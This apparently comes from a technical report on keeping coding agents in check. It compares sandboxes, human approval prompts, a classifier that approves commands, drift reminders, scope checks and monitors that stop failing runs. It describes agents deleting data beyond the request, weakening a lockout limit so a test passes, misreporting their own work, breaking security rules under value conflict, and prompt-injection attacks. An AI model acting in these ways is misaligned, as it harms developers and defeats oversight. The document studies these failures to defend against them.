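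Sandboxes take more work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, they are safe, but developers have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox is easy to set up for the auth.ts fix, because the agent needs the project's files and a way to run the tests, but not a live database. Moving a company's services to a new host is harder to sandbox, because the agent needs access to the systems that the sandbox would protect.

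Command rules catch only the dangers someone has described, so a script that looks for `rm -rf` would not have recognised the PocketOS deletion, which was a web request. Some toolmakers build rules into their own products. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* explains that when the company's database software detects an agent, it now refuses to run its most destructive commands until a person consents. Customers therefore don't each have to write the same rule. However, the check covers only Prisma's commands, and the company considers such refusals insufficient.

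### Human approval

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's article on auto mode reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 99 of every 100 prompts are safe, a perfectly careful person will approve 99% of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the prompt for one command showed a clearly dangerous one instead. (The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.)

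Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's model classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The counts for each combination show that the testers added little.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
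| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The person would still have to answer every prompt, which at five seconds each and $60 an hour costs about $8 per hundred prompts, not counting time lost to interruptions.

The testers had less at stake than developers do in their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and had already decided what it wanted to replace. But the behaviour of real users is consistent with the test results. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. In a quarter of interactive sessions, the user turned off permission prompts from the start.

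People seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people read the plans, but 39% is not a detection rate, because users may reject a plan when they dislike its design rather than because it is dangerous. Asking a user to approve one deletion plan may therefore protect a database better than asking them to approve a hundred individual commands.

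### A model that approves commands

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model classifier. It doesn't send every action to the classifier, because many carry little risk.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files or searching for text, go ahead at once. So do commands that match the user's own narrow rules.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them with version control.
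3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier then works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks anything doubtful. If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same text and reasons about it before making the final decision. Most actions never need the second stage, and caching means the rereading takes little extra compute.

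Anthropic tested the classifier, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had tried a dangerous action that went beyond the request, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
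| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, then over 10,000 calls the second stage avoids about 800 false alarms and lets one more dangerous action through. That is probably worthwhile on a practice project, but on a live database a single missed action could do more harm than 800 retries, so a developer might prefer the stricter first stage alone.

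The 17% figure is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 89% detection rate in the later experiment came from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, which may be easier to recognise than the actions of an agent trying to help.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" in a Git repository, and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. The request makes the deletion look authorized, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic instructs the classifier to block such a case because the request is vague and the action is destructive, but the classifier still makes mistakes when an earlier message resembles approval.

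A developer can reduce this uncertainty by naming the target and the limits in the request. A request such as "Delete the local branches that we have already merged, and leave the server alone" takes a few seconds longer to write, but it gives the agent and the classifier specific instructions to compare with the command.

False alarms do little harm in auto mode because a blocked action does not end the run. The agent receives the classifier's reason for the block and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the scaffold refers the decision to a person, or ends the run if no person is available. In the cost formula, F is usually one retry.

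The number of blocks doesn't show how much harm the classifier prevents unless someone checks whether the blocks were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

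Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not measure how often harm occurs in general.

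The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive justification could not influence the decision. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at recognising actions that went too far. With only the tool calls and no user messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested. Without the explanations and results, the classifier can't always determine where information came from, such as whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it is cancelling.

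Leaving out tool results also protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page, file or tool output to redirect the agent, for example to send private data to an outside address. Claude Code scans tool results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. The classifier then compares the agent's next action with what the user asked for. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this in July 2026 with 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. However, the test shows little about how much protection the classifier added, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode.

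Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens, so it is almost free for them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits the difference between edits and deletions, but the experiment with paid testers suggests that people who have already clicked through many routine prompts are unlikely to notice the one that matters. The scaffold should therefore ask about permanent actions and very little else.

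## Drift from the goal and checks against the stated task

Permission checks evaluate one action at a time, so they can miss an agent drifting from the user's stated task or constraints through a series of ordinary edits, each acceptable on its own.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing login test but keep the rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords. The test enters three wrong passwords, logs in correctly, enters three more wrong passwords, and expects the next correct login to work. It fails because the program doesn't reset its count of wrong passwords after a successful login, so the count is six instead of three.

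The right fix is to reset the count, but the agent raises the limit from five to ten. The test passes, and the agent truthfully reports this, but anyone guessing a password now gets twice as many tries. This is drift because the developer asked the agent to keep the limit. Without that instruction, the change would still be a bad fix, but it would not depart from anything the developer stated.

Other behaviour in the same run could look similar.

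| What the agent does | What it is | How it differs from drift |
|---|---|---|
| Takes "five wrong passwords" to mean five per day and works on that basis throughout | Misunderstanding | The agent follows one reading of the task, but the reading is wrong |
| Plans to edit one file, finds the bug in another and fixes it there | Justified change of plan | The method changes, but the task and the limit do not |
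| Fixes the count, then tidies the layout of the login page | Unrequested extra work | The agent does the task and breaks no stated limit |
| Makes nearly the same edit eight times while the test keeps failing | Loop | The agent is still working on the task but gets nowhere |

Extra work counts as drift if the developer ruled it out, for example by saying to change only the login code. Researchers define drift differently, and some include all unrequested changes. A record of a broken rule rarely shows whether the agent forgot the rule, misread it or overrode it. Studies of real use therefore mostly count broken instructions, while laboratory experiments can track how an agent's behaviour changes over time.

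### How often agents drift at work

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of a coding agent that thousands of Meta's developers use inside their code editor. The researchers read hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button and sorted the failures into specification drift, reasoning problems (in practice, loops) and tool call failures. Specification drift covers ignored instructions and unrequested changes.

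They then used language models to classify about 42,900 runs picked at random from five weeks of normal use. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best classifier overall.

| Failure | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
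| At least one of these | 29.2% | – | – |

Opus 4.5 drifted less than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often. A better model may therefore reduce one kind of failure without reducing the others.

The researchers wanted at least 80% of each classifier's alarms to be right, but they set no minimum for the share of real cases it had to catch. If exactly 80% of the alarms for ignored instructions were right, 12.8% of all runs would be confirmed cases, and any cases the classifier missed would add to that figure. The ignored-instructions category also includes faults that break no stated constraint, such as explaining too much.

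*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on developers' own complaints in 20,574 sessions, from 1,639 code repositories, that developers had made public. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done or corrected it. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates because the log did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

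The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of the episodes and misreported its own work in 22.6%. Over a quarter of the inaccurate reports also involved a broken constraint, for example when an agent claimed to have met a condition it had not. Tang and colleagues counted misread intentions (27.0%) and work beyond the request (10.2%) separately. In one episode, a developer wanted a small change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent built a full migration workflow.

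These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how many runs drift. When a developer repairs the code without complaining, the log has no record of the problem. The developers also chose to publish their sessions, and they may work differently from developers in private companies.

In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes, the only harm was the developer's extra effort and lost trust, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But among episodes with a resolution visible in the log, the agent corrected itself without being told in only 3%. Constraint violations made up 49.5% of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, compared with 32.3% in code editors.

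From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell by 0.000264 a day on a linear fit, or about 12 episodes per hundred messages over the whole period. A shift towards command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, may explain some of this decline. Over the same months, broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes.

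A growing share of complaints about broken constraints doesn't necessarily mean more violations. If complaints fall from 20 to 8 per hundred messages while the share about broken constraints rises from 30% to 50%, the number about broken constraints falls from six to four. Agents may have improved faster at writing correct code than at following instructions. The share about broken constraints also grew within each type of session. For inaccurate self-reports, the increase within each type was too small to rule out chance.

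### Why agents drift

Researchers have proposed several causes of drift, including long contexts, imitation of earlier behaviour, and conflict between the instructions and what the agent finds as it works.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested how length and imitation affect goal drift in a simulated investment firm. An agent traded shares for a stated goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, while receiving emails and news articles meant to push it towards a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score compares what the agent buys with and without this pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit the stated goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

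All four models, now long superseded, drifted to some degree. When the stated goal was profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell substantially in every model when they were told explicitly that profit was their only goal and to ignore emissions.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit and then return to cutting emissions. Longer first phases led to more drift, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after more than 90,000 tokens. To separate the effect of length from that of imitation, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single token repeated until the text was as long. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so length alone could not explain it.

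They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text. The agents drifted more when the context contained more of these random replies, which is consistent with agents copying their own past behaviour. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were too weak to rule out chance.

Newer models resist pressure better but can still drift when they take over from a model that has drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps of pressure, only the much older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Some continued to buy the wrong shares, while others identified the right goal but failed to get back to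 it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests.

This could matter when a developer hands a failing run from a cheap model to a stronger one. Starting a new context with the task and the current code might work better than passing on the whole history, though Menon and colleagues did not test this on coding.

A long context can also weaken some instructions more than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models eight formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and others banned something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules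 at any length.

The context in these trials contained 20 long descriptions of cloud tools. Gamage compared these descriptions with neutral text of similar length in two other models and found that their content accounted for 62% to 100% of their effect. Like the experiment with the repeated token, this suggests that what fills the context matters more than its length. However, a ban on bullet points is only a proxy for a ban on editing certain files, and models may stop following the two bans at different rates.

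Compaction can remove a constraint altogether. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed their limits when the summary preserved those limits, but the violation rate rose to 87% when the summary left them out. A summary such as "fix the login test" seems complete without the rule about five passwords, so the agent can't tell from it that a rule is missing.

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 requests in small software projects. In one project, the agent's instructions were to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of checking again before sensitive operations. The code contained comments in favor of putting security first. GPT-5 mini followed the instructions at first,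 but by the ninth request it broke them in all ten runs.

When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini resisted the comments. Its drift therefore depended on which values conflicted. A human engineer might also object to skipping a security check, but should tell whoever wrote the rule rather than quietly ignore the rule. The researchers designed these conflicts to force a choice, so the results don't show how often they arise in ordinary projects.

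The causes are hard to tell apart in real sessions. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of episodes to lost context and 36.5% to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. But in a log, an agent that lost track of an instruction in a long context can look the same as one that overrode it. A model assigned the causes, and its labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

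### Questions before the work starts

Some apparent drift begins with an incomplete request. Tang and colleagues found that the request had left something important open in 44% of the episodes where an agent misread what the developer wanted. In one case, the developer wanted numbered pages, but the agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. Asking the developer at the start which one they meant would have prevented this mistake.

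Agents are poor at recognising when to ask. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. The gaps were missing values, ambiguous requests and contradictions. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only if the question matched one of the gaps. The table shows the results for the 150 programming tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

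| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. Tasks have an average of 3.8 gaps, so an agent that independently finds each one 35% of the time would find them all in about 2% of attempts. At 80% per gap, it would find them all in 43% of attempts. The researchers also kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking. Ordinary requests usually leave less open, and a reasonable guess is often good enough.

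Asking everything at the start doesn't work well either. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Contradictions were the easiest to spot in advance because both statements were often in the description. Most other gaps showed up only when the agent looked at the data. The agent should therefore read the relevant files before it asks questions, and it can do this before it edits anything.

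Asking too many questions also wastes the developer's time. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps found, R, with the share of questions that are relevant, P, into a single score, 2PR/(P + R). An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores only 14.5%. On programming tasks, 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were relevant, so a developer would answer almost four questions for each relevant one. If each answer takes a minute and the developer costs $60 an hour, every relevant question costs about $4.

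A clarifying question at the start is worth asking if the answer prevents an hour of work on the wrong feature, but not if the agent could have found the answer in the code. It also can't prevent the agent from later drifting from an answer it understood.

### Requirements and plans

The developer can turn the most important constraints into tests. For the login task, one test might enter five wrong passwords and then the correct one, and pass only if the program refuses the last attempt. If the limit had been raised to ten, this test would fail as soon as it ran. It might take five minutes to write and seconds to run. A written list of requirements also helps a monitor. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the monitor caught more locked-in runs when it had such a list.

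Tests cover only the constraints someone thought to write down, and instructions such as "keep the design simple" are hard to test. The scaffold also needs to keep a protected copy of the test.

More precise wording can help the agent itself. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that shares the agent already held counted towards its budget, GPT-5 mini, which had sometimes strayed from its goal, followed it consistently, while the other models changed little. Gamage found that models kept following requirements after they had begun to ignore prohibitions, so rewording prohibitions as requirements might also help. For example, a developer could replace "do not edit files outside the login folder" with "before finishing, list every changed file and confirm that it is in the login folder". Nobody appears to have tested this on coding agents, and the agent's confirmation could be false.

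Having a developer approve the plan catches mistakes that are hard to express as a test. If the agent had proposed a full migration workflow for one database column in a plan, the developer would have seen the problem before the agent wrote any code. In the login task, the plan might include "raise the limit to ten", which a developer can reject in seconds.

The developer has to spend a few minutes reviewing each plan while the agent waits. For a one-line fix, reading the plan may take longer than reading the finished change. A plan also reflects only what the agent has found by the time it writes the plan. If the agent plans to reset the count, discovers that this breaks another test and then raises the limit, the approved plan won't show this. The scaffold can require a new approval when the plan changes, but only if the agent or a monitor notices the change.

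### Reminders during the run

Restating a constraint uses very few tokens. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes a method that keeps constraints out of compaction and carries them forward word for word. It used about 47 tokens and reduced violations after compaction to zero, though it failed in some harder tests. Suppose the scaffold also repeats those 47 tokens after steps 10 and 20 of a thirty-step run. The agent reads the first reminder in 20 later steps and the second in ten, which adds 1,410 tokens. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, this is 0.3% of all the tokens the agent reads during the run.

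Gamage reports that repeating the rules before they start to lose their effect restores compliance. The right interval depends on the model, because compliance with the ban on bullet points fell below half after about 11 turns in Mistral Large 3 and seven in Qwen 3.5.

Meta's Wink system sends a reminder only when it detects a problem. The system works as follows:

1. At a fixed interval, which was five steps in one test, the scaffold sends the run so far to a separate model. The agent carries on working in the meantime.
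2. The model decides whether the agent has drifted, got stuck in a loop or repeatedly failed to use a tool.
3. If it finds a problem, it writes a correction for this particular run.
4. The scaffold adds the correction to the context after the agent's next action. The user does not see it.

In one run, a developer asked the agent to use a particular code review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started collecting the changes and reading the code itself. After the system reminded it of the instruction, the agent ran the tool as requested and finished the task.

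Nanda and colleagues used a model to judge whether agents recovered from specification drift. Agents recovered in 88% of cases in runs with one reminder and 79% in runs with several. An agent counted as recovered if it made progress and did not repeat the same fault in the next 15 steps, even if it didn't finish the task correctly. The researchers also found that agents sometimes corrected themselves before a late reminder arrived, so the reminders didn't cause every recovery.

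Comparisons with a control group show a smaller effect. In one test, the system checked all runs for problems but sent reminders in only some of them. It found a problem in 18.6% of inspections in runs without reminders and 15.1% in runs with them, a reduction of just under a fifth. These figures cover all three kinds of failure, so the effect on drift alone could be larger or smaller.

For 15 days, Meta also ran the system on half of its normal traffic and turned it off for the other half. With the system on, sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens and engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These effects are much smaller than the recovery rates, partly because they are averaged over many runs that never needed a reminder. None of these figures measures drift directly.

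Reminders have limited effect if the agent has read a rule and chosen to break it. In a sample of runs where the agent did not recover, it had ignored the correction 37% of the time. GPT-5 mini broke the rule about login checks even though the scaffold had put it in the agent's general instructions, so repeating it might not have helped. An agent reminded about drift may also stop to consult the user, which takes some of the developer's time but is probably the right response to a real conflict.

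### Comparing changed files with the permitted scope

Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that starts in its permitted files and gradually moves into forbidden directories. Ordinary code can catch this without a model. The developer lists the folders the agent may change, and the scaffold can check each edit against the list and block it if it falls outside. Alternatively, the scaffold can wait until the end of the run, compare the list with all the files that have changed, and send unexpected changes back for review.

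The list of permitted files takes about a minute to write, and comparing the agent's edits against it takes almost no compute. This check would catch an agent that rewrites the login page while fixing the password count. It would also catch a common form of overreach that Tang and colleagues describe, in which a developer asks a question about the code and the agent treats it as permission to edit. For a question, the list is empty, so the check flags any edit.

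The limit also applies however long the conversation gets. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot arm. Software outside the agent's context stores an obstacle's position and checks each planned route before the arm moves, so safety does not depend on the model retaining an instruction from hundreds of steps earlier.

Simple rules can be more reliable than a model for this kind of check. Saebo and colleagues detected violations more consistently by searching the agent's code for a fixed pattern than by asking Gemini 3 Flash, although the model had the harder task of deciding whether each violation was deliberate.

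A scope check does not evaluate changes inside a permitted file. In the login task, the agent raises the limit in the same file that contains the bug, so the check passes. It also misses effects outside the project, such as changes to a live database.

The check can raise false alarms when the developer guesses the scope wrongly. For the matplotlib bug that doubled a figure's resolution, a developer might have permitted edits only to the display code, when the correct fix was elsewhere. Blocking the edit would prevent that fix, but if the scaffold prompts the developer to extend the scope instead, the developer only has to give one approval.

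### Whether instruction files help

Many developers put instructions in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold adds to the context in every session, so they don't have to repeat the same constraints in each request. Researchers have mostly tested whether the file helps agents solve tasks, and they disagree about its effect on cost.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small code changes, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. The file reduced median running time by 29% and median output tokens by 17%, but median total tokens barely changed. The researchers checked a sample of the results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt, but did not test whether the code was correct.

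*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on 438 tasks. Files written by a model had no significant effect on the success rate but increased the cost by 20% to 23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance, and increased the cost by up to 19%. Descriptions of the project's structure did not help agents find the right files sooner.

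Reading the file accounts for only part of the extra cost. The developers' files averaged 641 words, perhaps 850 tokens. Over thirty steps, that would add about 25,000 tokens, roughly 5% of the total in the earlier example, mostly at the cached price. Agents with a file also searched more, ran more tests and took more steps. On projects with developer-written files, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the file raised the average run from 40.7 steps to 45.3 and its cost from $1.15 to $1.30.

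*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The agents mostly failed because they implemented the change badly, which a description of the project could not fix. With only 17 tasks, however, the study had just a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

These results are weak evidence about drift, because an agent can pass the hidden tests while breaking a rule about which files to change or which tools to use. Gloaguen and colleagues also looked at the agents' actions and found that agents generally followed the instructions. Agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which the length and structure of such files,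 and the position of instructions within them, hardly affected compliance.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the agent needs and cannot find elsewhere in the project. One of Khatri's three projects had a useful example, a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. On average, with the file in its context, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and runs were about ten minutes shorter. The comparison covered only five tasks, so the saving may be partly luck, but a warning like this takes one line to write.

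## Interrupting a run that looks likely to fail

A monitor that predicts failure produces only a score, unlike a scope check, which can identify the file that the agent should not have changed. The scaffold therefore has to respond without information about what is wrong, or whether anything is. It can abandon the run, restart the task from the beginning, or warn the agent and let it continue.

These responses handle false alarms differently. In the earlier example of 100 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor flagged 15 runs that would fail and seven that would succeed. Abandoning all 22 loses the seven tasks the agent would have solved. Restarting them gives every task another chance, but the agent has to repeat its early work. A warning uses few tokens and leaves all 22 running, but it can disrupt a run that would have succeeded.

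### Abandoning the run

StopLoss, Liang and colleagues' set of five small models, abandons runs and does nothing else. It works as follows:

1. The researchers took finished runs, cut them into stretches of three steps and labelled each stretch with the run's final result. They trained the models to predict that result.
2. They chose an alarm level that would have stopped at most 5% of a sample of successful runs.
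3. In a new run, the models score the latest three steps at step 5, step 8, step 11 and so on.
4. The first time the average score reaches the alarm level, the scaffold ends the run.

Liang and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs, so they knew how each stopped run would have ended.

Whether stopping saves money depends on three quantities. Suppose that complete runs cost C in total and solve S tasks, so each solved task costs C/S. The monitor avoids a share g of the running cost, adds checks that cost a share m of it, and stops a share r of the runs that would have succeeded. The total bill becomes C(1 − g + m), and the number of solved tasks becomes S(1 − r). The cost per solved task is multiplied by

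(1 − g + m)/(1 − r),

which is less than 1 exactly when g > m + r. The savings have to exceed the cost of monitoring plus the share of successes lost.

The 425 SWE-bench Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44. Checking them with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, so m was 1.17. Those checks could not have saved money even by stopping every run at the start, because g cannot exceed 1. StopLoss's checks cost $0.44, so m was about 0.015, and it stopped three of the 306 runs that would have succeeded, so r was about 0.01. It therefore had to avoid more than 2.5% of the running cost to lower the cost per solved task. It avoided about 7%, which lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%.

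The table shows all four combinations of agent and benchmark. The change in total spending counts spending on the monitor and can be calculated from the other reported figures.

| Agent and benchmark | Failing runs stopped | Good runs stopped | Total spending | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | −5% | −4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | +0.2% | +0.2% |
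| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | −45% | −24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | −36% | −30.6% |

On SWE-bench Pro with Luna, the monitor stopped more good runs than bad ones, and the cost per solved task still fell by almost a quarter. The runs it stopped were much more expensive than average. By this measure, a team that solves 104 tasks instead of 144 has improved, because its spending fell even faster than its output. (The Pro runs come from only three projects, so the results might look different on others.)

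Cost per solved task is a poor guide on its own because it puts a low price on a lost fix. If each solved task is worth v to the developer, stopping pays only when

(g − m)·C > r·S·v.

Liang and colleagues' condition is the special case in which v equals C/S, the average cost per fix. In Luna's Verified runs, that cost was about nine cents. The monitor saved about $1.55 overall but lost three solved bugs, so it was worth using only if a solved bug was worth less than about 50 cents, and few people would run an agent on a bug worth that little.

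The same calculation can change which monitor is best. On Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each solved task cost slightly less with the small models as monitors than with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. But Opus 5 lost only five good runs, compared with nine for the small models, and still cut total spending by 30%. A developer who values the four extra fixes might prefer the more expensive judge.

The 4.5% saving is also fragile. In a slightly larger set of the same runs, the monitor correctly stopped eight failures, and three of them accounted for two-thirds of the avoided cost. Liang and colleagues calculate that the saving would disappear if monitoring cost 3.8 times as much. They also billed all the agent's input at full price, with no discount for cached tokens. If cached tokens were billed at a tenth of that price, the input for a 13-step run (the median length of Luna's successful runs on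 Verified) would cost about a quarter as much. The monitor's cost would stay the same, so caching alone could remove much of the saving.

Three runs show what the monitor responds to. In one on the mathematics library SymPy, the agent was still investigating nested sums at step 17. The monitor gave a failure score of 0.89 and stopped the run, saving 22 of the 31 cents it would have cost. In another SymPy run, the agent reported that its own tests passed and that it was ready to finish. The fix failed the hidden tests, but the score never rose above 0.55. This false completion looked like success from the latest steps. In the third run, on the library scikit-learn, the agent was struggling with a broken terminal at step 20. The monitor gave a score of 0.96, but the agent would have gone on to solve the task.

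An alarm level chosen on one set of tasks may not work on another. StopLoss aimed to stop 5% of successful runs. With Luna, it stopped 1% of them on Verified and 28% on Pro, although it ranked runs about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest the rate was higher on Pro because longer runs give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm. But the median successful run was only three steps longer on Pro (16 steps, up from 13), which adds a single check, so the monitor probably also gave successful runs higher scores there. A developer should set the alarm level using successful runs from their own projects and test it again when the work changes.

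Wang and colleagues' monitor, FailFast, saved more. With the alarm level set to stop about 5% of good runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens across four agent models: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained it only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, so its predictions carried over to other models. At this setting it also stopped 23% to 35% of failing runs, while StopLoss stopped only 5% of Luna's failing runs on Verified.

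By the break-even condition, stopping runs early clearly saves tokens on the 500 test runs by Qwen3.6-27B. At the 5% setting, FailFast stopped 51 failing runs and 16 that would have succeeded, which lowered tokens per solved task by about 16%. At the 25% setting, it stopped 114 failing runs and 80 that would have succeeded. This lowered tokens per solved task by about a third but lost almost a quarter of the solved tasks.

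### Restarting the task

Wang and colleagues did not leave those 80 tasks unsolved. The second half of their system, RestartSmart, starts the same model again on each task that FailFast stops:

1. After the alarm, the agent keeps running until it has made its next edit and then gone five steps without another.
2. The scaffold saves the agent's changes to the project's existing files as a patch, a record of edits that a program can apply or remove.
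3. A new run begins with the original code, a full allowance of steps and no record of the earlier conversation.
4. The new agent can inspect the patch, apply it or ignore it. Its instructions warn that the old edits may be wrong and tell it to reproduce the bug first.

The researchers found that a written summary of the old run tended to lead the new agent into the same faulty reasoning, so they gave it only the edits. When the scaffold stopped the old run as soon as the alarm went off, the new agent failed on 18.8% of the tasks that the old run would have solved, compared with 8.8% when the scaffold waited for the edits to settle.

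The table compares this method with a cold restart, in which the new agent gets nothing from the old run. Both start from the same alarms at the 25% setting.

| | Cold restart | Old edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| 114 runs that would have failed: now solved | 23 | 33 |
| 80 runs that would have succeeded: now failed | 22 | 7 |
| Net change in solved tasks | +1 | +26 |
| Success rate (66.6% without intervention) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
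| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The 26 extra fixes took as many tokens as about 219 average runs, or more than eight runs per fix. Without intervention, the agent needed one and a half runs per solved task. The extra tokens can still be worthwhile if the alternative is a developer fixing the bug by hand. At the 10% setting, the success rate rose to 69.8% with 30.3% more tokens, which is a smaller total increase but slightly more tokens per extra fix.

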